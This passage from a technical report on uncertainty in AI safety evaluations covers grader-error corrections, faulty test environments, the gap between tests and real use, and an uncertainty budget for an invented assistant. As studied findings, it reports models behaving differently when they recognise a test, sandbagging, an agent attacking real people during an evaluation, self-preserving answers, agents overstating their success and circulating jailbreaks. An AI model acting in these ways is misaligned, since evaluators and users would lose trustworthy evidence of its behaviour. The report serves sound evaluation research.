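where n is the number of test answers and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration sample. They also add a few imaginary observations to each count, which improves the interval in small samples. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. For the invented assistant, their method gives an interval from 0% to 4.6%, but it treats the 500 prompts as unrelated.

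Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labelling effort between harmless and harmful answers. For the invented grader, the rule gives a ratio of about ten to one, while the developer used three to one.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the gate directly. Their test starts from the assumption that the system is at or over the limit L and certifies it only if the flagged rate is too low for that to be plausible. A true rate of exactly L would produce a flagged rate of L′ = L × se + (1 − L)(1 − sp). The test then subtracts a margin, so the flagged rate has to be below

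L′ − 1.645 √[L′(1 − L′)/n + L² se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − L)² sp(1 − sp)/m₀].

The factor 1.645 keeps the probability of a false pass at about 5%. For the invented gate, L′ is 5.45% and the flagged rate must be below 3.5%, which allows 17 flags. The assistant had 15, so it passes. However, the test assumes that answers are independent. Multiplying the first term under the root by the design effect of 2.35 lowers the limit to 2.7%, or 13 flags, and the assistant fails. Like the Wilson interval, the formula uses the larger uncertainty at a true rate of 5%, which widens the margin.

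Feng and colleagues found that the test kept the false-pass rate near the intended 5% in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers. They caution that its bell-curve approximation may be less accurate when failures are rare, as they usually are at a safety gate.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the flagged rate in the large test and subtracts the average difference between the grader's labels and the human labels in the calibration sample, so it doesn't require estimates of se and sp. A refinement, PPI++, weights the grader's labels by how informative they are. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect grader, and that PPI++ with the best weight is even more precise. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people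 vote for the better of two AI answers, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The graders were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, which exaggerates the gap. The paper's simulations covered only true rates of 10% or higher.

Their formulas can still be applied to a rarer failure. Suppose the hypothetical developer had human labels for 400 randomly chosen answers and grader labels for 10,000 others, with all the answers independent of one another. The standard uncertainty would be 0.74 percentage points from the human labels alone, 0.64 with the correction, 0.57 with PPI and 0.48 with PPI++.

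PPI requires the calibration answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. The invented calibration set doesn't meet this condition, because a quarter of its answers are harmful. In that set, the grader flagged 93 of 400 answers and reviewers judged 100 harmful, a difference of −1.75 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 3.0% flagged in the test gives 4.75%, more than twice the corrected rate. The correction formula can handle the enriched sample, provided the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same there as in the test.

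| Method | What it assumes about the calibration sample | How it treats disagreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with an interval (Lee and colleagues) | The grader's two error rates match those in the test; the share of harmful answers may differ | Assumes none, or a rule fixed in advance that settles it |
| Test against a limit (Feng and colleagues) | Independent random answers, with the same two error rates as in the test | Assumes one correct label per answer |
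| PPI and PPI++ (Chen and colleagues) | A random sample of the same kind of answers as the test | Takes the human label as the truth |

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate by maximum likelihood while restricting the grader's error rates to a stated range. This can help when calibration data are scarce, but the estimate depends on whether the range contains the true error rates.

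It may also be better to do without the grader. Lee and colleagues work out when a fixed number of human labels is more useful for calibrating a grader than for measuring the rate directly, assuming unlimited free grader labels and equal sensitivity and specificity. At a true rate of 50%, a grader that is right 85% of the time is good enough to make calibration the better use, but at 2.2% it has to be right about 98% of the time. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough for that task. For a test as small as the invented one, having people label all 500 answers would take only 100 more labels than the calibration did.

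### When the calibration no longer applies

About 11 of the assistant's 500 answers are harmful, so most of the 100 harmful responses in the human checks must have come from other sources, such as older versions or other models. The grader may be better or worse at recognising harm in the new assistant's style than in theirs.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the output could raise a safety grader's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. A rise that large would lower the invented grader's sensitivity from 90% to 66%, and the corrected rate would be 3.1% instead of 2.2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders checked on one model's answers do worse on other models' answers, and that an attack's effect on a grader depends on which model is attacked.

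Reusing a calibration is even riskier when comparing models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested graders on exam questions answered by two models. On biology, one grader had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one of the comparisons, a shared calibration produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before trusting a corrected result. Sharing a calibration requires that the interval for the difference in J include zero, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

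A developer can measure specificity on the new system's own answers because almost all of them are harmless, but it has to estimate sensitivity from other data. For the invented assistant, a modest error in that estimate would matter little. With specificity at 99%, sensitivity would have to be as low as 41% for the true rate to reach the gate. An attack that hides harmful content from the grader could lower sensitivity that far, so for a gate on attacks, the developer needs to measure sensitivity on harmful examples produced by those same attacks.

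### When the reviewers disagree

Sensitivity and specificity have a clear meaning only if each answer has a correct label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous and then settled their disagreements. Only 132 responses were clearly safe or clearly harmful, and GPT-4o, used as a grader, matched the human label on 103 of these. The sample was chosen to include many responses on which automated graders had disagreed, so ambiguity is probably less common in an ordinary test. But leaving out the ambiguous answers would make a grader look better than it is, because those are the hardest for it to grade.

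Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate careless mistakes from real differences in interpretation. They also note that when a form allows only one answer, a rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable has to pick one, and people and model graders may make that choice differently. In an experiment with five commercial models as toxicity graders, the grader chosen by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the grader chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels.

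Hiring more reviewers averages out careless mistakes, but it doesn't resolve principled disagreements about what is harmful. Someone has to decide what share of reviewers must call an answer harmful for it to count as harmful, and Guerdan and colleagues treat that cutoff as a policy choice. The cutoff belongs in the definition of the measurand, so the developer should calibrate the grader against it and, as with other definitions, also report the result under a stricter cutoff. PPI doesn't help here because it can't correct a bias in the human labels it relies on.

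### Test environments

An agent's test environment includes memory, time limits and software, and a fault in the environment can look like a lack of ability in the agent. The best evidence for this comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported results for the same Claude model and scaffold under six resource configurations. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest configuration, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources. Raising the cap to three times the recommended resources reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts but did not detectably change the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then raised the success rate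 by almost 4 percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. With the extra resources, the agent could use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages.

The first change repairs the test, while the second changes what it measures, since working with ample memory takes a somewhat different ability from working without it. Dropping the crashed attempts at the strictest setting would have raised the score by about 6% of its value, although fixing the crashes barely changed it, so this simple correction can mislead. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the task, with the two chosen so that their scores are indistinguishable. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory added only 1.54 points, so the 6-point difference depends on the tasks as well as the settings.

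The tasks can be faulty too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in a benchmark, even though it had gone through human review and attempts to exploit it before release. In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the automatic check did not match; for example, one check required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since release. In 29%, the environment itself was at fault. Some tasks had more than one defect.

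After the repairs, scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, according to the conference abstract by Buchanan, Linderman and Re. The two weakest agents scored lower than before. The ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958), so a leaderboard would look much the same, but a capability gate depends on the score itself. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the defects mainly held back agents that could otherwise have solved them. Faulty tests can therefore understate ability most for the capable systems that a gate is meant to catch.

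SWE-Bench Pro, like Terminal-Bench, has errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and notes that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases. Suppose a capability gate is set at a 50% success rate and an agent can solve 60% of workable tasks. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, the agent scores 42% and stays below the gate.

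Time limits can have a similar effect. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired benchmark ran out of time. Extending the limit closed a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 and narrowed the gap for a smaller model from 30 points to 5.

### Comparing scaffolds

The scaffold's effect on an agent's score is easy to confuse with variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that unchanged agents' scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models through three scaffolds on 50 tasks. The same model's success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero.

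*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) added the missing control by rerunning the same combinations with nothing changed. The study used seven models and three scaffolds. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as a rerun. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, eight of the 12 differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

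The exceptions are large and depend on the model. The scaffold OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit the length limit, but it led one of its rivals by 14 points with another model. An average scaffold effect would therefore be a poor correction for any particular system. Testing the exact system avoids the problem if the scaffold is fixed. If outsiders can choose their own scaffold, as they can when a model's weights are public, a capability gate should be based on the strongest one they could plausibly use, with the test rerun to check that its lead isn't due to chance.

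Environments can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, two families of models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off web access.

### What carries over to safety gates

All these environment experiments measured coding ability. Their results apply fairly directly to a gate on cyberattack capability, where an agent also works with tools and time limits, although the sizes of the effects will differ. Most of the faults would make a false pass more likely at such a gate.

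The 6- and 12-point figures are of little use for estimating a chat assistant's harmful-answer rate, because that test has no files to edit and no program that checks the solution. Evaluators still need to inspect failures and rerun the test under different settings. For example, a length limit might cut an answer off before the harmful part, or the software might record a failed request as a harmless answer. Either fault would make the assistant look safer than it is. For a gate on an agent's harmful actions, a crash could stop an action before it happens, so a more reliable environment might raise the measured rate.

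If a fault in a grader or test environment can be fixed, the tester should fix it and rerun the test. If the tester has measured the size of a bias, they should correct the result for it. If they know only a plausible range for the bias, that range has to count as uncertainty in the result.

| Error | Treatment |
|---|---|
| False flags | Fix by reviewing every flagged answer if there are few; otherwise correct with sp and carry its uncertainty |
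| Missed harmful answers | Correct with se and carry its uncertainty |
| Grader calibrated on other systems or attacks | Fix by recalibrating on the new ones; carry a wider uncertainty for se if harmful examples are scarce |
| Reviewers who disagree on principle | Fix the rule in the measurand and report the result under another reasonable rule |
| Crashes and failed requests | Fix and rerun; never count them as harmless or as failures by default |
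| Defective tasks | Fix and rerun; if only the automatic check was wrong, regrade the saved attempts |
| Memory, time and length limits | Fix them to match the use that the gate covers; carry the effect of the remaining choices |
| Scaffold | Fix it as part of the system, or test several if users can choose |

The distinction between rerunning and regrading comes from the version rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0. A change in the first part of the version number means old results must be rerun, and a change in the second part means they need only be regraded. A gate based on a benchmark should therefore specify the version. Terminal-Bench's maintainers also adopted Anthropic's method for choosing resource limits and gave every task eight hours.

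For the invented assistant, the developer allows ±0.5 points for environment settings. This is a Type B evaluation, because it rests on judgment about the settings rather than on repeated tests. The ±0.5 points are the outer limits of the plausible effect, not a standard uncertainty, and equal two or three answers in 500. If ten failed requests were counted as harmless, and those prompts were typical, the measured rate would be only about 0.04 points too low. The limit on answer length is a bigger concern, because long and detailed answers may be the most harmful. The developer can check the allowance by running the same prompts with a higher limit and comparing the change in the rate with the change from a rerun at the original limit.

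## Differences between test conditions and real use

With a perfect grader and 50,000 unrelated prompts, the developer of the hypothetical chat assistant could narrow the 95% interval for its rate of harmful answers to 3.0% ± 0.15 percentage points. But if real users send prompts unlike those in the test, the rate in real use could be far outside that interval.

A rate measured in one group of users can differ greatly from the rate in another. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) applied the same automated grader to coding-agent sessions from two groups. Agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the AI research organisation that published the study. The first rate has a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.2%, but using it to predict the second would give an estimate more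 than ten times too high. The two groups may have used different models, so differences in their requests may not explain the whole gap.

### Reweighting the test results

When a tester knows how the mix of prompts differs, a simple formula corrects for it. The tester sorts the prompts into categories, measures the rate r in each, and weights it by that category's share w of real use:

rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

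where the shares add up to 1.

In the invented test, 400 of the 500 prompts are ordinary and 100 are sensitive. The grader flagged four answers to ordinary prompts (1%) and 11 to sensitive ones (11%), so the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3.0%. The developer's measurand gives every scenario family equal weight, which fixes the mix at 80% ordinary and 20% sensitive prompts. The mix will differ in real use, so the developer needs to know how the rate depends on it.

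| Sensitive share of real use (invented) | Flagged rate | Standard uncertainty from sampling, if prompts are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.55 points |
| 20% | 3.0% | 0.74 points |
| 30% | 4.0% | 1.00 points |

The developer judges that sensitive prompts will make up 10% to 30% of real use, which gives an allowance of ±1.0 point. Like the ±0.5 points for environment settings, this allowance is an outer limit estimated by judgment. The sampling uncertainty grows down the table because more of the result depends on only 100 prompts.

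The developer could use a much smaller allowance if it had logs from an earlier version. Suppose it labels 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts from these logs and finds that 20% are sensitive. The 95% interval for that share is about ±2.5 percentage points. Each one-point increase in the share adds 0.1 points to the flagged rate, so the allowance shrinks to ±0.25 points, provided the new version attracts similar users.

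Reweighting assumes that, within each category, the assistant fails as often on test prompts as on real ones. But testers may write blunter sensitive prompts than distressed users would, and the assistant may handle blunt prompts better. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer test prompts in each.

### Use that nobody tested

The formula needs a failure rate for every category of use, but some categories have no measured rate. The invented test, for example, consists of single messages, so it provides no rate for long conversations. If a share q of real use is untested, the failure rate in that share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The overall rate then lies between (1 − q)r and (1 − q)r + q, where r is the failure rate in the tested part.

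That range is q wide, no matter how many prompts the tester has run on the rest. The figures below start from 3.0% and leave out sampling and grader errors.

| Share of real use that nobody tested (invented) | Highest possible rate | Highest rate if untested use is no worse than the sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
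| 20% | 22.4% | 4.6% |

If the developer assumes nothing about untested use, the upper bound exceeds the gate once 2.1% of use is untested. If the developer assumes that untested use is no worse than the sensitive prompts, up to 25% of use can be untested without the bound exceeding the gate. The reassurance in the last column therefore depends almost entirely on this assumption, and the developer should say what supports it.

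A small test can replace the assumption. Finding no harmful answer in 30 unrelated long conversations would put the failure rate for such conversations below about 10%, at 95% confidence. If long conversations make up a tenth of real use, the upper bound then falls from 12.7% to about 3.7%, whereas testing another 30 single messages would barely lower it.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Few developers publish a comparison of their test results with what happened after release. The most detailed comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the newer model would give bad answers in real use. The study covered about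 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

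With an error of a factor of two, the invented assistant's rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.0%, which includes values on both sides of its gate. A rate as high as 3% may well be easier to forecast accurately than the rate of something as rare as calculator hacking. But this method used real conversations, and there is no obvious reason to expect a handwritten test to be more accurate.

For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. A developer with good monitoring data should therefore check any forecast against the previous model's rate.

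Williams and colleagues also separated two causes of error. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations, so any difference from its real rate had to come from the test environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Reweighting would not have repaired those worst misses, because it corrects only the mix of prompts. (The mix probably matters more for handwritten tests, since successive versions of ChatGPT have similar users.)

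Even this large sample left out some kinds of use, including business accounts and conversations with attached files. It could also easily miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Outsiders can apply the method to public conversations, but the results are less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

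### Models that recognise tests

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The test therefore produced very little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't consider this possibility. In a test of 500 runs with the same share, only 20 runs would provide such evidence. Even if the model didn't fail in any of those 20, a failure rate of up to 14% in such runs would remain plausible.

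The 96% figure does not show a bias in either direction, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and act as usual. The figure should also be compared with the rate in real use, where the same model might raise the possibility too. Williams and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-5.2 and found that its reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

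The main worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, which makes the measured rate of bad behaviour too low. Some experiments support this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. Hobbhahn (2025) similarly reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on tests by Apollo Research, that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

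The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replicated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

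The most direct comparison with real use, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), also found worse behaviour in tests. It examined how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. A wrong description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

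A model's interpretation of a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognizes the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Two test sets that a model recognizes equally often could therefore bias measured compliance in opposite directions.

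A developer should therefore publish both how often a model recognizes a test and how that recognition changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but the card gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed or in which direction.

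Several kinds of evidence can narrow the doubt:

- The tester can compare recognition rates in tests and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a model called Beam and finds similar rates, except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarks that the user is attempting a jailbreak. Similar rates are reassuring, but they count only what a model writes down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.
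- Running real tasks inside the test software helps to locate the cause. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) did this with coding tasks from AISI's own staff. If the task itself makes the model suspicious, it would probably do so in real use as well, and the test is still representative. If the software does, the tester can make it more realistic.
- Researchers can strengthen or weaken a model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening it in one model cut the rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it changed almost nothing. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) finds neurons involved in both awareness and refusal, so an intervention may change refusals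 directly.

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't gives weaker evidence. The most blatant traps are also the easiest to recognise, so the two groups contain different prompts.

### Capabilities that testers fail to bring out

A test can underestimate what a model can do if the tester uses poor prompts, too few tools or too little time. A faulty test environment can also make the score too low. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities covers only one test configuration if it omits how the tester tried to elicit them.

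The bias is toward underestimating capability, because a success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that nobody found the right approach. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) concludes that evaluations can confirm a capability but cannot definitively prove its absence. A narrow interval around a low score does not account for this bias. A model that scores 40% ± 3 points with simple prompts might still reach 55% with better tools and further training.

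Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to deal with. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to hide their abilities during tests and others as decoys. A second team tried to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the first phase, the second team misjudged four of the five models.

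Testers are better at uncovering hidden abilities when they can alter the model. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied 11 models trained to hide their abilities unless given a password. Moving one internal signal close to its level in an honest reference recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as retraining the model did. But the researchers knew what honest performance looked like, which an evaluator of a new model doesn't. The signal also varied with how the model had learned to hide its abilities.

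Testers can increase elicitation effort in steps, for example with better prompts, then stronger tools, then retraining on similar tasks, and report the score at each step. If the score is still rising at the last step, it is only a lower limit on the model's capability. If it has levelled off, there is stronger evidence that the capability is low, though a sandbagging model could produce the same pattern.

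This problem matters less for the invented assistant, because its gate doesn't cover the worst that an expert could get out of it.

### Users who adapt

People who want harmful answers learn from refusals and share the wordings that work. A fixed set of prompts doesn't capture this behaviour, so the measured failure rate is too low for these users. The reweighting formula also fails, because their behaviour changes both the failure rate within a category and the category's share of real use.

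A small number of such users can determine the result. Suppose a jailbreak that works 80% of the time starts to circulate, and the hypothetical assistant's rate on all other prompts stays at 3.0%. The overall rate reaches 5% once the jailbreak appears in 2.6% of prompts.

Expert attackers can show how much effort a successful attack takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

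The number of hours testers need to find a jailbreak is useful evidence about an attacker who starts from scratch, but someone who copies a published jailbreak can skip that work. The measurement also doesn't give the rate of successful attacks in real use, which depends in addition on how many people try and how quickly a successful method spreads. To limit this uncertainty after release, the developer has to watch for new attacks and measure how long it takes to block them.

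### Changes after the test

After a test, developers change a system's instructions, filters and tools, and users find new things to do with it. These changes can raise or lower the rate. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the typical behaviour varied more during a single model's time in service than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that variation, but an earlier test could not cover those updates.

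The real rates of 11 out of 20 behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The invented assistant's 3.0% rate would reach the gate if it rose by a factor of 1.67. A developer that has made a few releases can calculate the usual size of such changes from its own records and base an allowance on that.

The best safeguard is to run the same grader on real traffic after release and compare the result with the forecast. The developer should also repeat the test after any significant update and give each result an expiry date. A new kind of tool is the hardest change to allow for, because the old records contain nothing like it. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

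### Whether to put a number on the mismatch

Keller and colleagues list one open question in AI measurement as how well tests before release predict risks after release. They also observe that some results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

One option is to use judgment to estimate an allowance for the mismatch between test conditions and real use. Leaving the allowance out amounts to setting it to zero, which is also a judgment and usually a worse one. Critics can dispute an explicit allowance of ±1.0 point, and the developer can later compare it with real data. Metrologists accept judgment as a basis for a Type B evaluation of uncertainty, so the practice has a long history outside AI.

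The other approach is to state the test conditions and make no claims about other conditions. On this view, inventing a number is worse than admitting that the uncertainty is unknown, because readers can't separate the invented number from the measured components once they are combined. A symmetrical allowance is also misleading when the error is probably in one direction, as with weak elicitation.

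The evidence supports an allowance for some mismatches but not others. An allowance works well for the mix of prompts, because the developer can measure the shares and the formula converts them into a rate. For changes between releases, an allowance of a factor of five would have covered most of OpenAI's forecasts, though not the 21-fold miss. Past experience can be a poor guide for test recognition. The line about a benchmark lowered cheating by about 4 points with Fable 5.1, but by 27 points with the next version. Four days earlier, peralice had written about this ability as one that current models lacked.

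Stating the test conditions works when the developer can enforce them. For example, if the tests covered only single messages, the developer can limit the assistant to single messages. But no developer can restrict a release to users who don't look for jailbreaks, or to situations that a model mistakes for a test. When conditions can't be enforced, the people deciding on the release still have to estimate how much results will differ in real use, and a list of conditions doesn't help them do that. Many will assume there is no difference, which is the mistake that the first approach tries to prevent.

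A developer should therefore use an allowance where data connect the test to real use, and make it one-sided where the evidence supports only one direction. Where the direction is in doubt, the developer can calculate how large the effect would have to be to change the decision. For the invented assistant, the rate of harmful answers would have to increase by a factor of 1.67. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated almost five times as often without the line about a benchmark as with it. Nobody knows whether the rate of harmful answers would change in the same way, but a much smaller effect would put the assistant over its gate. The developer would therefore have good reason to run its own prompts with and without signs of a test before relying on the 3.0%.

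## Combining the components in an uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget is a table that puts every source of uncertainty on the same scale, combines them and shows how much each one contributes. The developer of the invented chat assistant has corrected its harmful-answer rate to 2.2%, and that figure has five sources of uncertainty. The choice of prompts, the grader's specificity and the grader's sensitivity already have standard uncertainties. The other two sources have allowances, ±0.5 points for environment settings and ±1.0 point for the mix of real use. Adding all five would overstate the total uncertainty, because errors from unrelated sources are rarely all in the same direction.

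### The GUM procedure

The GUM sets out the calculation in this order:

1. Write the measurement equation, which shows how the result depends on each input.
2. Correct the result for every known bias.
3. Give each input a standard uncertainty, from repeated observations (Type A) or from other information (Type B).
4. Multiply each standard uncertainty by its sensitivity coefficient, which is the change in the result when that input changes by one unit. (This has nothing to do with a grader's sensitivity.)
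5. Square these contributions and add them up, with an extra term for each pair of correlated inputs. The square root of the sum is the combined standard uncertainty.
6. Multiply it by a stated factor, usually 2, to get the expanded uncertainty.

For the invented assistant, the measurement equation is the grader correction with two more terms:

r = (f + e + m + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1).

Here r is the corrected rate, f the flagged rate, and se and sp the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The terms e and m are the errors that the environment settings and the mix of prompts may have introduced. The developer's best estimate of both errors is zero, so these terms don't change the result of 2.2%. The equation includes them because the developer doesn't know that the errors are zero.

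The coefficients come from differentiating the equation, or from changing one input slightly and recalculating. The coefficients of e, f and m are all 1.12.

The squares in step 5 come from averaging the squared error of the result. Suppose an error of δ₁ in one input moves the result by c₁δ₁, and an error of δ₂ in another moves it by c₂δ₂. The square of the total error is c₁²δ₁² + c₂²δ₂² + 2c₁c₂δ₁δ₂. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the last term averages to zero, leaving only the squares. If they have a correlation of ρ, it averages to 2ρ(c₁u₁)(c₂u₂), which is the extra term in step 5.

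Types A and B describe how the tester estimated an uncertainty, and both go into the sum in the same way. The developer counted the grader's errors on 400 checked answers, so those two uncertainties are Type A. If it had copied the grader's error rates from a supplier's documentation, the uncertainties would be Type B.

The procedure works for rates because they are numbers, but it doesn't cover the label on a single answer, which is a category such as "harmful". *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) notes that the GUM has no method for categories and proposes one that gives each possible label a probability.

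### Turning an allowance into a standard uncertainty

An allowance of ±a has to become a standard deviation before it can enter the budget. If every value between −a and +a is equally likely, the average squared error is

(1/2a) ∫ x² dx from −a to a = a²/3,

so the standard uncertainty is a/√3, or about 0.58a. The ±0.5 points for environment settings become 0.29 points, and the ±1.0 point for the mix of real use becomes 0.58.

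NIST's guidelines on measurement uncertainty recommend this flat distribution as a reasonable default when the tester knows only the limits. If values near the middle are more likely, a triangular or normal distribution may be a better choice. A triangular distribution gives a standard uncertainty of a/√6, and a normal distribution with nearly all its probability inside the limits gives about a/3. For the invented assistant, using triangular distributions for both allowances would lower the combined uncertainty only from 1.63 to 1.55 points, so the choice of shape makes little difference. Forgetting to divide by √3 would matter more, raising the combined uncertainty to 1.93 points.

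A one-sided allowance needs a correction to center it. Suppose the developer decided that the limit on answer length could only hide harmful answers, lowering the flagged rate by up to 0.5 points. The middle of that range is 0.25, so the developer would add 0.25 points to the flagged rate as a correction and use ±0.25 points as the allowance.

### The invented assistant's budget

| Input (invented example) | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Coefficient | Contribution to u, in points | Share of the variance |
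|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of prompts and answers | Type A | 1.17 points | 1.12 | 1.31 | 65% |
| Grader specificity | Type A | 0.57 points | 1.10 | 0.63 | 15% |
| Grader sensitivity | Type A | 3.0 points | 0.025 | 0.08 | Under 1% |
| Environment settings | Type B | 0.29 points | 1.12 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Mix of real use | Type B | 0.58 points | 1.12 | 0.65 | 16% |
| Combined | | | | 1.63 | 100% |

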